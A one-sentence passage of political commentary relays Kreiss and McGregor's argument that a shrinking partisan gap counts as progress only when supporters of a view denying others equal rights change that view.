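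Kreiss and McGregor's argument also suggests that if one party's supporters hold a view that denies other people equal rights, a smaller partisan gap is an improvement only if it shrinks because those supporters change their view.
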